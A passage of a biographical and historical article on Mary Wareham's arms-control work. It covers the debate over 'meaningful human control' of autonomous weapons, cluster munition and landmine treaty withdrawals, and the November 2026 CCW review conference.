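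The distinction is hard to apply. Human Rights Watch classed the C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, as automatic. Yet it cited an estimate that the operator has only half a second to overrule the machine. People also tend to trust automated systems despite evidence that they are wrong. Human Rights Watch seems to have had just this kind of supervision in mind when it said that some weapons with a person "on the loop" should count as fully autonomous.

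Wareham's own reason for leaving existing weapons alone was tactical. She told Topol after the Harop strike in 2016 that campaigners would start "pointing out the contradictions" later, but that "if you start off like that you can't get anywhere".

By 2020 she was more specific, telling Collective 20 that the Campaign was not "going after existing weapons systems", and giving Iron Dome and Phalanx as examples. But some of the weapons she said it was going after were already in use. The table compares five of the weapons she named, based on descriptions by Human Rights Watch and Topol.

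| Weapon | Main targets | Human role | Within the Campaign's aim in 2020? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx (US ships) | Incoming missiles and aircraft | Limited; it can find, track and fire at targets by itself | No |
| Iron Dome (Israel) | Rockets and artillery shells | An operator must approve a launch almost at once | No |
| SGR-A1 (South Korea) | People in the demilitarised zone | Officially a soldier orders each shot; reports describe an automatic mode | Yes |
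| Harpy (Israel) | Radars | None once it is hunting | Yes |
| Harop (Israel) | Radars | A person can override it in one mode | Yes |

The amount of human control does not explain which weapons she included, since Phalanx can operate about as independently as the Harpy, while the SGR-A1 officially fires only on command. A better explanation is that Phalanx and Iron Dome are defensive. Campaigners told Topol that they had no problem with defensive weapons but were concerned about offensive ones, partly because these might target people. But the SGR-A1 is also used defensively, to guard a border, and newer versions of Phalanx can fire at small boats and helicopters, which usually carry people.

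Wareham's other examples included an American anti-ship missile, a British experimental aircraft and drone swarms. Under her November statement, the SGR-A1 in automatic mode would clearly be banned as a weapon that identifies and attacks people. The Harpy and the anti-ship missile are meant to attack objects, so they would be banned only if their users could not meaningfully control them.

UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) had already raised doubts about a line between people and objects as targets, because a weapon designed to destroy equipment can still severely harm civilians in a city. For example, the Harop, a drone designed to hunt radars, hit a bus. The Campaign's caution probably helped start talks, but it also kept campaigners from fully using their most relevant evidence.

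### "Meaningful human control"

Topol credits *Losing Humanity* with the concept of "meaningful human control". The report contained a similar idea, since it treated token supervision as no supervision, but the phrase came from Article 36, which used it in its April 2013 paper on British policy. UNIDIR traced the phrase to that paper in 2014. One of the concept's originators, in an account published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, credits Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36. In 2016, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* quoted Article 36 to explain the phrase.

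Article 36 originally set three requirements for each attack. The people responsible must have enough information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive step to start the attack, and those who plan and carry it out must be accountable for the result. In 2016 Article 36 added that the technology should be predictable, reliable and understandable to its users, and that people may need to be able to intervene in time. It also explained why a person who merely presses a button when a computer prompts them is not really in control.

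The Campaign did not insist that governments adopt these details. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote that they had been left open "to foster conversation and agreement", but that it was time to address them.

Scharre showed how difficult that would be. He asked Topol to imagine a weapon sent after Osama bin Laden. In the simplest case, the operator sees bin Laden run around a building and releases the weapon like an attack dog. Scharre thought the operator was still in control. In the second case, bin Laden runs inside, and the operator does not know who else is there or whether he will seize a human shield. In the third, the operator knows only that bin Laden is somewhere in a city and tells the weapon to hunt for him. At some point it becomes odd to say the operator is meaningfully involved, but Scharre could not say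 exactly where.

Roff raised a similar problem about time, asking Topol whether a person had to pull the trigger or could choose a target days, months or years in advance and leave the weapon to find it. She thought a drone with facial recognition was already feasible, and that the Campaign might not count it as autonomous because a person had chosen the target. "I think there is a big grey area that the campaign doesn't address," she said.

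Article 36 had developed a partial answer with Roff herself. If the surroundings are equally complex, a weapon that searches a larger area or operates for longer is less predictable, so its user has less control. Information also goes out of date, because civilians may move into the area or the commander's aims may change. On this view, Scharre's operator loses control steadily as the search widens, and Roff's operator loses it as time passes. But Article 36 did not say how large an area or how long a delay would be too much.

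Wareham gave a much firmer answer in her November 2020 statement. A treaty prohibiting weapons that use sensors to identify and attack people would rule out Roff's facial-recognition drone, however recently someone had chosen the target. It would probably also rule out the simplest version of Scharre's example, if the weapon had to recognise bin Laden for itself. The rule is clearer because it is broader, and it would forbid some attacks that Scharre considers to be under human control.

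Another reason to keep the definition vague was that a strict one would have brought existing weapons back into the debate, which campaigners were trying to avoid. UNIDIR cited Scharre's observation that large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the 2014 talks. UNIDIR also thought that a precise definition might not be necessary, since the laws of war contain other undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering".

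Governments preferred flexible language when they chose their own wording, as the United States had with "appropriate" levels of judgment. Britain later declared that weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. Campaigners quoted in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomed the admission that a limit was needed, but complained that the policy lacked detail. In 2013, a British minister had similarly promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control", but Article 36 pointed out at the time that British military doctrine did not rule out fully autonomous attacks.

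The vagueness had some benefits. It probably helped make human control the main common ground at the first CCW talks. In a report for a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, Cottier (2023) used the phrase to propose a compromise between an outright ban and no regulation. Under it, all states would recognise that lethal weapons operating without meaningful human control can never comply with international law.

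The argument over the word "meaningful" has continued. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) called it "overly vague, far too contentious" and suggested "mindful" instead, to emphasise deliberate, conscious judgement. Article 36 had answered this kind of criticism ten years earlier, arguing that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until governments agreed what human control required. The same is true of "mindful". A commander could not tell from the word how long a weapon may search a city before someone has to check on it.

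## Arms work at Human Rights Watch and the treaty talks, 2021 to 2026

After handing over the Campaign, Wareham was advocacy director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch until 2024. She then became deputy director of the Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division and managed its arms programme, according to her staff biography.

Wareham's job covered many kinds of weapon, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led her to work on the older ones again. Human Rights Watch lists ten articles by her between March 2021 and October 2023, including four about cluster munitions, all written after the invasion.

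### Autonomous weapons after the handover

Wareham published *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* on 24 March 2021. New York's police had recently tried out a four-legged robot, and a member of the city council had proposed a law against arming such machines. The Geneva talks were held under the CCW, which deals with weapons used in armed conflict, so a new CCW protocol would not stop a police force from putting a gun on a robot.

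In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot predict, and limiting the rest. The recommendation closely resembled Wareham's statement of November 2020, and she wrote an article about it. Governments would find such a proposal harder to dismiss from the ICRC than from a campaigner.

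New Zealand, Wareham's own country, changed its position that November. Its disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, announced that the government would seek a binding treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Wareham had not counted New Zealand among the thirty countries supporting a ban in her 2020 survey, and she titled her article on the new policy *New Zealand Comes Off the Fence on Autonomous Weapons*.

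Two weeks later the CCW held its five-yearly review conference, which ended on 17 December 2021 without an agreement to negotiate. Human Rights Watch (2021) accused major military powers of blocking what the majority wanted. Common Dreams (2022) reported that by the following November the organisation was setting out alternatives to the CCW, such as a separate conference or the UN General Assembly.

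In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC jointly asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. Guterres repeated the deadline in a report to the General Assembly in August 2024. He wanted to prohibit weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons. Wareham responded for Human Rights Watch that, given the broad support for action, governments should start negotiating without delay. The deadline was tight, but governments had negotiated each of the two earlier treaties in under two years once they moved the talks outside the CCW.

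The United States preferred voluntary commitments, and in 2023 it issued a political declaration on military AI that dozens of countries endorsed. Wareham rejected that approach in a November 2024 statement to CCW members, published by Human Rights Watch (2024). She said that the time for principles, codes of conduct "and other voluntary measures has passed", much as she had said in 2018.

The following May she urged states to open negotiations on a treaty "this year", according to Human Rights Watch (2025). They did not.

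### Cluster munitions in Ukraine

On 11 May 2022 Human Rights Watch published *Intense and Lasting Harm*, a report on cluster munition attacks in Ukraine. The organization's website lists the report among Wareham's work. Researchers interviewed witnesses and examined photographs and videos of the attacks. They identified the weapons partly from pieces of rocket and unexploded submunitions, the smaller explosives in cluster munitions.

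They found that Russian forces had used at least six types of cluster munition and caused hundreds of civilian casualties. On the first day of the invasion, a missile carrying submunitions struck outside a hospital in Vuhledar and killed four civilians. An attack in Mykolaiv on 13 March killed nine people who were reportedly queuing at a cash machine. Ukrainian forces also appeared to have used the weapons at least once, in an attack on the Russian-held village of Husarivka.

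Neither Russia nor Ukraine had joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so its ban did not apply to them. The general laws of war did apply, and Human Rights Watch argued that firing wide-area weapons into populated places violates them. The report had stronger evidence about Russian conduct than Ukrainian conduct because researchers had less access to places under Russian control.

The United States, which is also outside the Convention, agreed in July 2023 to send Ukraine artillery shells containing submunitions. American officials said Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells and that Russia was already using cluster munitions widely. Ukraine promised not to fire them into cities and to record where it used them, so deminers could clear the ground later. The Pentagon said no more than 2.35 percent of the submunitions would fail to explode.

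Wareham opposed the transfers. Human Rights Watch had found that Ukrainian cluster munition attacks on Russian-occupied Izium in 2022 killed at least eight civilians. The organization also doubted the failure rate, because submunitions often fail more frequently in mud or vegetation than on a test range. The study of the M85 had found the same weakness in official figures fifteen years earlier. Ukraine's promises could reduce the danger to civilians, but farmland near the front would still be unsafe.

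The transfers also created a problem for members of the Convention. In July 2024 Wareham wrote that American cluster munitions were reaching Ukraine through Germany, which had joined the treaty. Members may not help anyone use the weapons, and campaigners say this forbids them to let shipments cross their territory. But the treaty does not explicitly mention transit, and American forces kept the shells at their own depot.

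### Governments leave the treaties

That same month Wareham appealed to Lithuania not to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Lithuania's defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, argued that cluster munitions work well against troops and vehicles spread over a large area, and that a country threatened by Russia should not give up a weapon Russia uses. Parliament approved the withdrawal by a large majority, and on 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty.

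Human Rights Watch objected that the weapons would endanger Lithuania's civilians, since it would use them on its own soil if Russia invaded. It also feared that other governments would follow. Twelve days after Lithuania's departure, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland announced similar plans on 1 April.

The five governments gave much the same reason as Kasčiūnas. Russia had never joined the Mine Ban Treaty and was using mines on a large scale in Ukraine, where minefields had slowed attacks by both armies. The ministers said the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and they wanted their forces free to use any effective means of defence. They promised to keep following the laws of war. All five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026.

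Lithuania's decision may have made the later ones easier, but the governments were all responding to the same war and might have left anyway. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty. Its foreign minister argued that weakening the stigma on mines would make it easier for others to use them.

Ukraine, a member since 2006, could not leave so easily. Withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a member at war at that point remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine therefore declared that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which Ukraine had joined.

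The treaty does not provide for suspension, and its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch rejected the Ukrainian declaration on those grounds. Its reading of the text is the stronger one, because the rule on withdrawal exists to keep countries bound during a war. The Ukrainian government's military argument is harder to answer, because Ukraine was defending its territory against an army that had not accepted the same limit.

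The United States had already weakened the ban on antipersonnel mines in November 2024 by agreeing to supply them to Ukraine. American officials said the mines would become inactive when their batteries ran out. Wareham condemned the decision. At the time, Ukraine still accepted that the treaty applied to it.

Landmine Monitor, which Wareham helped create, recorded 6,279 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2024, the highest number since 2020. Civilians made up about 90 percent of the casualties whose status was known. Its sister publication on cluster munitions counted 314 casualties that year, all civilians, including 193 in Ukraine. Both totals come from the 2025 editions and are minimums, because many wartime casualties go unrecorded.

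### Wareham's departure from Human Rights Watch

By 20 January 2026 Human Rights Watch listed Wareham as a "Former Deputy Director", without giving a leaving date or a new job. Her biography still described the post as current in September 2025. The organisation then published a job advertisement, *Deputy Director, Arms*, with applications due by 2 November. The advertisement did not name her, but the dates suggest that she left in late 2025 or early in January 2026. The European Leadership Network, a security policy group, still gave her old title in its biography of her in April 2026.

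### From the General Assembly back to Geneva

Campaigners had meanwhile gained support at the UN General Assembly, which passes non-binding resolutions by vote. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It asked Guterres to collect governments' views, which led to his report of August 2024. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, by 166 votes to 3, which set up consultations in New York.

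The Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third resolution in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5. The United States had voted for the first resolution but joined Russia in voting against this one. The votes showed that most governments wanted action, but none of the resolutions opened treaty negotiations.

The GGE in Geneva had been working since 2024 on "a set of elements of an instrument", but its mandate did not specify whether the instrument would be a treaty. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) asked CCW members to finish the text and, at their review conference in November, agree to negotiate a binding instrument.

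The experts held their last session at the start of September. On September 4, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged them to adopt the draft unchanged or strengthen it, warning that "Anything less would undo the progress" of twelve years. They adopted a weaker text in the early hours of September 5.

The final report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system. It affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But Human Rights Watch (2026) explained that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes. The experts removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. They also limited the text to international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, rather than international law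 as a whole.

The cuts affected several of the campaigners' main arguments. Article 36 had treated predictability and reliability as conditions of meaningful human control, and Wareham had relied heavily on ethical arguments. The narrower legal scope would also leave out the police robots she had written about in 2021. Despite its warning a few days earlier, Human Rights Watch judged the weakened report a sufficient basis for negotiations. It had a tactical reason, since rejecting the report would have left campaigners with no agreed text to take to the review conference.

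They also had more support than before. Seventy-six states now favoured negotiations, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70 of 128), but that was not enough under the consensus rule.

### The review conference, November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations. On 12 November, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres told delegates in a video message that a binding instrument should include "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

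On the first day, Monday 16 November, Russia objected to the agenda. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates continued their talks informally to get around its veto. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines.

Russia was the most obstructive government at the talks, but other countries also resisted binding rules. Two EU diplomats named Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

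Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International followed the drafting closely. The table shows how the central commitment changed during the week, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| Stage | What the draft would have committed states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
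| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Final decision | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had backed the first version, and a dozen states had wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, opponents had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". Those words were already in the GGE's mandate, so the change would have given the experts the same task they had just finished.

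The Russian delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. In the last hours it objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase Guterres had used, and both were dropped. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

Negotiators announced the agreement at 4:30 on the morning of 21 November. NPR (2026) reported that states have two years to draw up the instrument, which could be legally binding or optional. The United States got neither the five years it had asked for nor a commitment to voluntary guidelines alone. But the decision does not guarantee a treaty, and Russia or any other member can still block one.

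News organisations gave higher counts of supporting states than Human Rights Watch had in September. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report, said that around 100 countries supported binding rules. That figure may include governments that wanted such rules but had not formally called for negotiations. The opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers.

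The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said armies were already deploying the technology and delay put civilians at risk. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that Human Rights Watch called the result disappointing.

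The danger drones pose to civilians is well documented, but the evidence of autonomy's role in it is less clear than the campaigners' urgency might suggest. Drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to UN figures cited by NPR, but people still controlled them remotely. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a wide scale.

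Løvold concluded that governments serious about protecting people would now have to pursue rules outside the CCW. The experts working within the CCW must report back in 2028. The conference's chair, Julien Thöni, said the experts would have to work out which weapons humanitarian law could prohibit and which it should only regulate.
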